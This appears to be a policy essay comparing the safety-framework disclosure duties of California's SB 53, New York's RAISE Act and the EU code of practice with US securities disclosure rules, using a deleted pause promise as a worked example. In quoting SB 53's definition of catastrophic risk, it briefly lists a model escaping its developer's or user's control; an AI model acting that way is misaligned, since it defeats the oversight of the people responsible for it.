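# Securities disclosure law as a precedent for mandated disclosure of AI safety frameworks

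## Disclosure duties in securities law and in the AI safety laws

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under rules that California, New York and the European Union have introduced since 2025, the largest of these companies must write down how they manage catastrophic risk from their models, publish or file the document, and account for important changes to it. Companies that sell shares to the American public have had comparable duties since the 1930s. They must describe their business and its risks at fixed intervals and report certain events within days, and they can be sued over statements that mislead investors. Some ninety years of filings, lawsuits and research therefore provide evidence about what happens to a company's commitments once the law requires it to state them, a question that is still new for AI. Some AI developers are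 now subject to both sets of duties, because Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had listed their shares by November 2026.

### A deleted promise under California law

Suppose a developer's published safety policy promises to pause training if a model becomes able to help a novice build a biological weapon before adequate safeguards exist. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company's leadership decides it can no longer keep the promise, and someone deletes it from the policy. Whom does the company have to tell, and by when?

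California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which must meet two tests, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws. First, the company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. (One high-end AI chip from 2023, running at its peak rate, would need about three thousand years to perform that many.) Second, the company and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

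A company that meets both tests must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, its documented protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

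The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer thinks a model could become dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone else has it. None of the ten requires a developer to promise a pause. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, and an accurate description of a lax approach would seem to satisfy that wording.

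The words "comply with" make the framework enforceable. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. A promise that no statute required is therefore enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue.

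The developer can lawfully delete the promise, because SB 53 does not prohibit weakening a framework or require approval or a waiting period. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which in the example means by 31 March. The developer gives this notice on its own website after making the change, and it need not mark what it removed or send a copy to anyone.

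The order of events matters a good deal here. A company that starts the forbidden training run on Monday and deletes the promise on Tuesday has broken its framework. A company that deletes on Monday and trains on Tuesday appears to be in the clear, provided it publishes in time. (Appears, because the text does not settle which version binds the company during the 30 days when the old one may still be on its website. A company that leaves the old promise up while acting against it also runs into the statute's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance.)

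The duty then depends on what "material" means, and as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, SB 53 does not define "material modification". The act's rule for counting training compute uses nearly the same phrase for changes to a model, also without defining it. The framework must describe the criteria that trigger updates to it, so a developer could write its own test of what is material, but it is not required to.

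Other provisions of SB 53 would give outsiders little help in spotting the deletion. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. But a promise to pause training applies before a model is deployed, when no such report is due. For models in internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The act bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety, but a deletion that follows the rules is not a violation.

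### Where New York and the European Union differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed final amendments that brought it close to the Californian model. The amended text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, has the same size tests, ten topics, yearly review and 30-day period for a material modification. On 31 March 2027 the company in the example would therefore have the same disclosure duties in New York as in California.

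One difference of wording may turn out to matter. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, where California asks how the developer "approaches" it. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and the act expressly rules out lawsuits by private persons. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to believe so reasonably, against 15 days from discovery in California. (Both states cut this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

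The larger difference is that in New York a new office inside the Department of Financial Services administers the law and has power to write rules. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which neither statute now requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. Although its name resembles that of a securities filing, the statement is only required to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if that information changes materially, so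 deleting a safety promise from a framework would not trigger an early renewal.

In the European Union, by contrast, the main reader is the regulator. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following a code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show this by other means, and enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

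The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that first commits signatories to adopting a framework. The chapter includes several requirements that the American statutes leave out. A signatory must state and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art" and remain so. This is a standard of quality, so a company that deleted its only serious safeguard might violate it even if it explained the change candidly.

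For every update, material or not, the signatory must write a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, access to the unredacted text within five business days of approving the update internally. For the company in the example, that means Monday 8 March. Every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, the signatory must assess its own adherence to the framework and record each departure with the reasons for it. Neither American statute requires a developer to record its own lapses in this way.

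The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summarised framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) drew the same contrast between SB 53's public transparency reports and the disclosures to regulators in the EU. In the example, Californians learn of the deleted promise within a month, though no one has to file the change with a state agency. In Europe, the regulator learns of it within a week, but the public may never learn of it from the EU disclosures.

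### The state of the laws in December 2026

SB 53 gives no agency a general power to write rules for frameworks, so the Attorney General and the courts will have to determine what "material modification" means. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, and the Legislature will then decide. In New York, a bill introduced by Senator Gounardes would go beyond disclosure by requiring the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

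The federal government has tried to override state AI laws but has not yet passed a statute to do so. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and the objection that none of them can override a state law by itself. The objection matters for SB 53 because that law yields to federal law wherever federal law preempts it.

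Congress could preempt state AI safety laws. As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on 23 July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on 19 November, but not the full text, of changes that would turn this clause into a floor and let more protective state laws survive. Citing Politico, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats take over both chambers in January. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive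 federal legislation. If Congress set a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state's 30-day rule is "more protective" than the federal rule.

### How securities disclosure works

Federal securities law began with a choice much like California's. Before 1933 many states had "blue sky" laws, under which an official could refuse to let a company sell shares that he judged unfair or unsound. After the crash of 1929 Congress could have given a federal agency the same power, but it chose to require disclosure instead. Louis Brandeis had argued in *Other People's Money* (1914) that publicity would discipline bankers where direct control had not, and President Roosevelt told Congress in March 1933 that the government should not appear to vouch for the soundness of any security. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement and give investors a prospectus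 before it sells shares to the public, but it allows the company to sell even a terrible investment if it describes the investment truthfully. The act also makes it unlawful to tell a buyer that registration means official approval.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies to keep disclosing information after they sell securities. A company must file regular reports if it lists its securities on a national exchange, if it has sold securities under a registration statement, or if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Such a company is called a registrant. A private AI developer can grow very large without becoming a registrant if it stays below these shareholder thresholds.

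Registrants file periodic reports and current reports. The periodic reports are a Form 10-K each year and a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. The 10-K lists the risk factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky, and the 10-Q updates that list for material changes. A company files a current report on Form 8-K, generally within four business days, when an event listed in the form occurs, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. The list is closed, and no item on it mentions safety policies. American law imposes no general duty to disclose every important fact as it arises. A company must disclose what a rule or form requires, and whatever else is needed to keep its own statements from being misleading.

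Most of these duties cover only material facts, and securities law has a settled test for materiality, while SB 53 does not. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described such a fact as one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. It rejected the lower court's standard, which asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because companies afraid of liability would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to securities fraud. For events that may never happen, such as the merger under negotiation in that case, a court weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company.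 A 10% chance of a deal that would double the share price can therefore be material even when a near-certain change of office lease is not.

A reasonable investor may well care that a company has deleted its promise to pause training, because keeping that promise would mean forgoing revenue in some circumstances. The investor may also be pleased by the deletion. Materiality in securities law concerns effects on shareholders, so a risk that falls entirely on other people counts only to the extent that it affects the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

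The AI statutes protect those strangers. Both American acts provide that a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, which excludes the kind of harm that securities law exists to address. A court that borrowed the securities test for "material modification" would therefore have to replace the reasonable investor. It might ask what a reasonable member of the public would consider important, or whether the change affects the chance of a catastrophe as the act defines it. Under either test, deleting a promise to pause looks material, whether the framework is original or imitates others. It is much harder to say whether rewording a threshold or moving a decision from a board committee to an executive would be material.

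### The comparison, duty by duty

In the essay *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that AI companies should regularly report the measurements they already use to run their systems, in a common format, much as accounting standards make companies report their finances. Regulators would then learn what normal operation looks like before writing detailed rules. The California Legislature gave a similar reason in its findings for SB 53, without naming securities law. It found that developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but unevenly, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

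O'Reilly's claim is about the numbers in company accounts, which follow detailed standards and are checked by an outside auditor. A frontier AI framework is mostly prose about what a company intends to do, so it more closely resembles the narrative parts of a securities filing, such as risk factors and descriptions of company policy. The case for standardised accounts does not automatically apply to those parts. The table pairs each duty with its closest counterpart on that basis.

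| Duty in the AI laws | Nearest securities counterpart | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Code of ethics for senior officers; description of cybersecurity risk management in the 10-K | A registrant may have no code of ethics if it explains why. A large frontier developer must have a framework and comply with it. |
| Review the framework every year | Annual report on Form 10-K | A review that changes nothing need not produce a public document. A 10-K is due every year regardless. |
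| Publish a material modification and its justification within 30 days (EU: changelog and access for the AI Office within five business days) | Form 8-K, including its item on amendments to the code of ethics, within four business days | The 8-K item calls for the date and nature of the amendment, with no reasons. |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model (California, New York) | Prospectus with each public offering | SEC staff may review and comment on a registration statement before the sale. No agency reviews a transparency report before release. |
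| Report a critical safety incident (California 15 days, New York 72 hours; EU two to 15 days for serious incidents) | Form 8-K on a material cybersecurity incident, four business days after the company judges it material | The 8-K is public. The American AI incident reports are exempt from public records laws. |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework (California, New York) | Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule | Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 but must prove intent or recklessness. Only the Attorney General can seek the AI laws' penalties, and statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. |

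## What economic theory predicts about mandated policy statements

Some AI developers published safety frameworks before any statute required them to. The simplest version of the economic theory of voluntary disclosure implies that disclosure laws are unnecessary, because companies will volunteer the information anyway. The effect a mandate can have therefore depends on where that version is wrong.

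### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague on it, such as "at least three apples", but may not lie. Suppose every count is equally likely. If buyers paid for the average, 50 apples, when a box had no label, every seller with more than 50 would do better to label theirs. The remaining unlabelled boxes would then hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too, and so on until only empty boxes had no label. Economists call this process unraveling, and it also applies to vague labels. A seller with seven apples would write "at least seven", so a buyer who reads "at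 least six" should assume exactly six.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about his product but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

By this logic, the public should treat a developer with no framework as the worst of developers, and should read a promise of "appropriate" safeguards as a promise of the weakest safeguards the word allows. Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law that requires it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. (He also told readers to view this policy conclusion with extreme caution, because the theorem fails once disclosure has a cost.)

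The argument depends on several conditions. Someone must be able to check the seller's claim easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no agreed meaning. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, and they must assume the worst if the seller doesn't disclose it. They must also agree on what counts as bad news, and shareholders and the public may disagree about whether a promise to pause training is bad news. Finally, buyers must know what to ask. Grossman wrote in a footnote that a disclosure law seems most useful for something like a house, which can have so many defects that a buyer has no idea where to start. The ten topics in the American AI laws roughly serve as a list of questions for outsiders to ask.

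### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. According to Zhu's slides on the paper, *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager releases information above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest, and the threshold falls as the cost falls. In the apple market, suppose a credible label costs the seller the price of ten apples. A seller with 20 apples gets 10 after paying for the label. Unlabelled boxes hold between zero and 20 apples, so they sell for the average, which is also 10, and this seller is indifferent. Sellers with fewer than 20 don't label their boxes. If the label costs 20 apples, the threshold rises to 40.

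The cost can also explain why companies don't disclose old information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models companies that differ in how recently they observed their own condition. It finds that companies with recent observations pay to certify them, while those with sufficiently old ones stay silent.

A mandate would require disclosure from the developers with the weakest safety frameworks, who would otherwise stay silent. This information could matter most, because the worst developer may account for most of the danger from frontier models, whereas buyers of ordinary goods might gain little from telling one poor product from another. A mandate also places the burden of disclosure on every developer and creates a risk for the public, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief. Sending the full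 document to a regulator, as under the EU code of practice, reduces this risk but leaves the public less able to draw its own conclusions.

### When the company may not know

Managers are often reluctant to release earnings forecasts, even when doing so would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Verrecchia's cost does not readily explain this reluctance. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained it by arguing that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has a forecast.

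Suppose only half the apple sellers have counted their apples, and buyers cannot tell which. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, so a missing label is no longer such bad news. The price of an unlabelled box settles at about 41 apples, and every seller who has counted fewer than 41 leaves the box unlabelled, so buyers cannot distinguish these sellers from those who have not counted. If nine sellers in ten have counted, the price drops to 24. Sellers' inability to prove that they lack evidence keeps the market from unraveling, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019).

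A duty to disclose only what one knows does little to solve this problem. A company that breaches the duty can claim it did not know, and a company that expects bad results benefits from not running the test. The mandate must require companies to investigate the risks, or at least to disclose whether they did. The American AI laws partly do this by requiring developers to summarize their risk assessments, but developers still choose most of the tests.

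There is some precedent for a reporting duty that gives companies new knowledge about themselves. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007), a comparative study of American disclosure policies, describes how a 1986 law made factories report the pounds of each listed chemical they released. Companies had to build systems to measure and add up their pollution, often for the first time. Managers could then change their practices because of what they had learned, as well as under outside pressure.

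### Why a promise is different

A company's promise about its future conduct can be sincere when published and false a year later, because a competitor moved faster, money ran short, or the danger threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing. A report of an existing fact, such as the number of apples in a sealed box, doesn't have this problem. An honest and careful company can therefore report facts with little fear of liability, but making promises exposes it to a risk of liability that honesty can't remove. The risk is greater for precise promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke them, so liability discourages companies from being precise.

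Grossman's treatment of warranties comes closest to this problem. A seller who cannot prove quality can promise to pay if some observable event occurs, as when a lawyer charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Such a promise conveys information because it costs a bad lawyer more than a good one. A promise to pause training could work the same way, but only if outsiders can see whether the triggering event has happened, and the developer usually runs the tests that would show this.

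Grossman also described an opposite effect, which comes from liability for omissions. After a loss that nobody foresaw, investors can sue a company for failing to mention the possibility, so the company mentions everything in advance and its disclosures become too noisy to reveal its quality. Together, the two effects should lead companies to write disclosures that list many possible harms but make few commitments. Researchers can test this prediction by counting boilerplate in company filings. The first effect should be weaker under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because only the state can seek their penalties.

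### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration and estimate nothing. A company can publish a specific promise, worth 10 to it in trust, sales and recruitment, or a vague one, worth 4. Events force it to depart from the specific promise with probability 0.3. The penalty for a detected departure is 50, and *d* is the probability that someone detects it. Nobody can prove a departure from the vague promise, so it carries no liability. The expected penalty on the specific promise is 0.3 × 50 × *d*, or 15*d*, and the company prefers it only if

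10 − 15*d* > 4, that is, if *d* < 0.4.

Better monitoring can therefore backfire. If a regulator raises the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.5 to improve compliance, the firm instead makes a vague promise that commits it to nothing definite.

Suppose the company can amend the promise openly, at a cost of 5, when events turn against it. The expected cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the specific promise is worth 8.5 at any detection rate *d*. The company will amend only if the cost of 5 is less than 50*d*, the expected penalty for quietly breaking the promise, so *d* must be above 0.1.

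| Detection rate | Vague promise | Specific promise, no amendment allowed | Specific promise, amendment at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 9.25 | 9.25 (the company departs quietly) |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5.5 | 8.5 (the company amends) |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 8.5 (the company amends) |

The promise is now revisable, and readers who understand this may value it at less than 10. The company still prefers it to the vague promise as long as readers value it above 5.5.

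Lawmakers can change three of the quantities in this example: the penalty, the minimum content of the promise, and the cost of amending it. If the company has no right to amend, raising the penalty has the same drawback as raising the detection rate, because the company will make the specific promise only while the penalty times the detection rate stays below 20. If it can amend, a heavier penalty no longer discourages the specific promise. It instead encourages the company to announce its departures, because concealing them is worthwhile only while the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of amending. If a large developer expects the embarrassment of an amendment to cost it more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a single fine would not be enough to make it amend, even if detection were certain. The developer would have to fear penalties for several violations, or damage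 to its reputation from being caught.

A rule on minimum content removes the vague option. At a detection rate of 0.5 and with no right to amend, the specific promise is worth 2.5, which is less than the vague one but better than nothing, so the company would still make it. But a law can require precision more easily than ambition. Suppose the company can make an equally precise but undemanding promise, worth 6, that events force it to break only 5% of the time. After an expected penalty of 1.25, this promise is worth 4.75, more than either of the others. (If the company can amend for 5, the demanding promise wins again, by 8.5 to 5.75.) A statute that requires thresholds but accepts any threshold gives companies a reason to choose undemanding ones. The EU code's "state-of-the-art" standard is an attempt to control ambition as well.

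A promise binds a company less when it is cheap to amend. The illustration treats every departure as forced, but a company often has a choice. Suppose that breaking the promise would earn it 12. If the company cannot amend and faces an expected penalty of 25, it keeps the promise. If it can amend for 5, it amends and takes the 12. Cheap amendment therefore raises the 0.3 chance of departure. But if amendment costs too much, the company goes back to the vague promise. At a detection rate of 0.5, this happens when the cost exceeds 20. The new text and justification that SB 53 requires cost little to produce. Most of the cost of amending must therefore come from people who read the justification and act on it, because without them the developer can revise its promise almost for free.

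### Whether anyone uses the information

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, doubt that readers will make proper use of what is disclosed. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and surveyed the empirical literature on areas such as loan terms, medical consent and contract boilerplate. They concluded that mandated disclosure chronically fails, and that its costs generally far exceed its benefits even where it seems to succeed. They consider the failure inherent in the technique because too many unlikely things must go right. Lawmakers must choose the right scope and amount of information. Companies must accept the duty, interpret it and assemble the data. Readers must then obtain, understand and analyze the information. (If ten such steps each succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed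 about 35% of the time.) Summarizing their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence against mandated disclosure concerns mainly unsophisticated people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or surgery. Few of those people will read a frontier AI framework, whose likely readers are regulators, researchers, journalists, rivals and large customers, so the argument about confused readers is much weaker here. They also argue that mandated disclosure can drive out better regulation because it lets lawmakers feel that they have acted, and this argument applies directly to AI frameworks. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what kind would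 help. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

Fung, Graham and Weil agree about much of the record but disagree about the reason for it. According to the abstract of *Full Disclosure*, their comparison of eighteen policies found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". In their account, a policy works through a cycle in which users receive information and change their choices, which gives companies a reason to change. Users must find the information valuable, be able to understand it, and have it in a suitable form when they decide.

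Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that revenue rose for restaurants with high grades and fell for those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The safety sheets that American employers must provide on workplace chemicals failed in almost every respect. In one study workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many saw little chance of changing their job or the chemicals.

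By these tests, a safety framework looks more like a chemical sheet than a restaurant grade. It is technical, experts disagree about the subject, and a member of the public cannot avoid a catastrophe by choosing another developer. Fung and colleagues describe how such information can still work through intermediaries. American banks must disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighborhood. The data are of little use to an individual borrower, but community groups used them to document discrimination and negotiate with banks. Corporate financial reports also depend on expert intermediaries. In both cases, the intermediaries could compare standardized figures across companies, but the American AI laws do not require such figures.

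A disclosure could help decide between the two accounts if it met the conditions set by Fung and colleagues: comparable information, capable intermediaries, and readers who can penalize the developer. If large customers, insurers or regulators still never changed a decision in response to a developer weakening its framework, that would lend considerable support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that mandated disclosure itself is at fault. If they did respond, and developers then delayed releases or tightened security, the failures elsewhere would seem to come from poor design. Another unread document that changed nothing would fit either account, and longer frameworks would show only that companies had written more.

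Evidence of changed conduct has to come from outside the disclosures, as it does in the better before-and-after studies. Factories sometimes reported sudden drops in pollution after changing how they estimated it, and a developer could likewise report a safer model after redefining a threshold. If opponents of New York's pending bill on minimum standards cite the existing law as a reason to reject it, that would support the claim that disclosure drives out better rules.

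## Statutes and cases on reporting a changed or abandoned policy

Since 2003, American securities law has had a rule for listed companies that publish a code of ethics for senior officers and later change it or let someone depart from it. The rule followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had done business with it through partnerships in which he had a stake. Enron's board had approved the arrangement under the company's code of ethics.

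### The code of ethics rule

Congress addressed such conflicts of interest in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which told the SEC to make companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior finance officers, and promptly report any change to the code or waiver of it. The securities scholar Langevoort (2010) points out in *Placebo Statutes?* that Congress could have banned the conflicts, as it banned loans to senior executives in the same act, or made companies report each conflict as it arose, but did neither.

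The SEC wrote two rules to carry this out. The first, Item 406 of Regulation S-K (the SEC's catalogue of what filings must contain), also covers the chief executive. eCFR's current *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics* defines a code as written standards "reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing" and to promote honest conduct (including the handling of conflicts of interest), accurate disclosure, compliance with the law, internal reporting of violations, and accountability. A company without such a code must explain why.

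The second rule, Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K*, gives a company four business days to report the date and nature of an amendment. The company need not give reasons or report technical, administrative or other non-substantive edits. For a waiver, it must give the date and name the officer who received it. A company can post this information on its website instead of filing it if it has announced in its annual report that it intends to do so. The posting must stay up for at least 12 months, and the company must then keep the information for another five years in case the SEC asks for it.

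The form defines a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from the code. It adds an implicit waiver, which is a failure to act within a reasonable time on a material departure that an executive officer knows about. Suppose a finance chief awards a contract to her brother's firm, against the code, and the chief executive hears of it in April. If he does nothing, the company has waived the code without anyone deciding to, and it must report her name. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent. A developer whose executives ignore a forbidden training run has violated its framework, but it has no duty to announce the departure. (The implicit waiver has a practical weakness, because the company itself must work out when a "reasonable" time ran out and the four days began.)

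### How companies used it

If Section 406 worked as intended, companies would report within days the kind of conflict that brought down Enron. *Placebo Ethics* (Rodrigues and Stegemoller, Virginia Law Review, 2010) examined 200 randomly selected companies and found a single waiver disclosed under the section over five years.

To find out whether that meant executives were behaving well, the two researchers used a separate SEC rule that requires companies to list transactions with their own executives in the annual proxy statement to shareholders. Any listed deal that breached the company's code should also have been reported months earlier as a waiver. In 33 instances, a company seemed to have violated Section 406 by not reporting a waiver. In another 70, the company disclosed a deal but had no waiver to report because its code was too weak to forbid the deal.

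Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected every waiver that companies filed with the SEC under the section in the six years after the act passed, and found 36. Share prices generally did not react to the waivers. They infer that companies used waivers to disclose harmless matters and revealed troubling ones less visibly, if at all.

The rule itself may have weakened the codes. Announcing a waiver is embarrassing, and a company can avoid the embarrassment by writing a code that needs no waivers. *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010), a post on the blog Truth on the Market, reports that its author had predicted this and saw Rodrigues and Stegemoller's study as a vindication. But the post also concedes that the study could not confirm the prediction, since the codes might have been just as weak before 2002. Rodrigues and Stegemoller looked only at what followed the act, so someone would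 still have to compare codes from before and after it.

Companies could also avoid reporting by reading the word "waiver" narrowly. Many codes allow a conflict of interest if independent directors review the deal and find it fair. On the narrow reading, directors who approve such a deal are applying the code, so there is no waiver to report. In December 2002 a committee of the American Bar Association wrote to the SEC that a finding of no violation should not count as a waiver, and asked it to say so in the rule. The SEC adopted the rule without addressing the point. According to Langevoort, the narrow reading then probably spread among securities lawyers, and the SEC did nothing to stop it. By 2010 he knew of no high-profile case challenging it. *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* (Mori 2006) called the reading "hypertechnical" and proposed that companies report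 every approval.

A frontier AI framework could give developers the same loophole. Suppose it says that the company will pause training at a certain threshold "unless the safety committee determines that the risk is acceptable". If the committee makes that determination, the company can continue training without modifying or violating the framework, so it has no change to justify in public.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller concluded that the SEC should scrap the waiver rule and require immediate disclosure of executives' deals with the company, whatever its code says. The company would then no longer control when the duty arises. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to report a specified event, such as training a model past a given capability level without given safeguards, whether or not they had promised to avoid it. Langevoort agrees that Section 406 achieved little, though he blames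 Congress's drafting more than the SEC or the lawyers. He also doubts that a broader rule would have exposed the worst deals, because the insiders involved would have hidden them anyway. He thinks such rules are valuable mainly because they let investors sue under federal law once the deals become known.

Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare, Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* reports that companies generally disclosed waivers on their own websites, so the 36 filings understate the total. Those website notices may be gone after 12 months. SB 53 also relies on the developer's website, so anyone who wants a full history of deleted promises would be wise to save each version as it appears.

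A study of later filings gives more detail on amendments. Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues (2024), in *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8-K*, analyzed all 2,121 filings under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020, or about 125 a year. Using software that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, they found one group of waivers and three of amendments: updates and clarifications, mergers or splits of codes, and substantive changes. Companies filed fewer reports in later years, and a growing majority of these were updates and clarifications. The filings had no significant effect on share prices, but they did affect trading volume and volatility. Cullinan and colleagues suggest that investors disagreed about what the changes meant. If so, the lack of a price effect would not by itself show that investors ignored the filings.

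The codes grew longer in the same period. A team at the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business compared the codes of 350 large companies in 2008 and 2019 and found an average increase of 29%, or 1,760 words. Much of the new vocabulary concerned subjects such as sustainability, trafficking and bullying. Companies might not have to report amendments on many of these subjects, because Item 5.05 covers only provisions that apply to the top officers and relate to the SEC's definition of a code.

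### The clock for cyber incidents

The deadline under Item 5.05 starts when the company amends its code or grants a waiver. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, by contrast, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The SEC had issued guidance on such incidents since 2011 and proposed the binding rules that led to Item 1.05 in March 2022 (SEC, 2023).

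Suppose intruders copy a customer database on Monday 3 May 2027, security staff notice a week later, and management concludes on Monday 24 May that the theft is material. The Item 1.05 report is due on Friday 28 May, 25 days after the theft. Management must reach its conclusion "without unreasonable delay", but Item 1.05 sets no fixed deadline for doing so. If management concludes in good time that the theft is immaterial, the company does not have to report it under Item 1.05.

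The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The company can omit technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone the report, initially for up to 30 days, if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. California and New York exempt all AI incident reports from their public records laws. They could similarly publish the reports by default and withhold those that would be dangerous to release.

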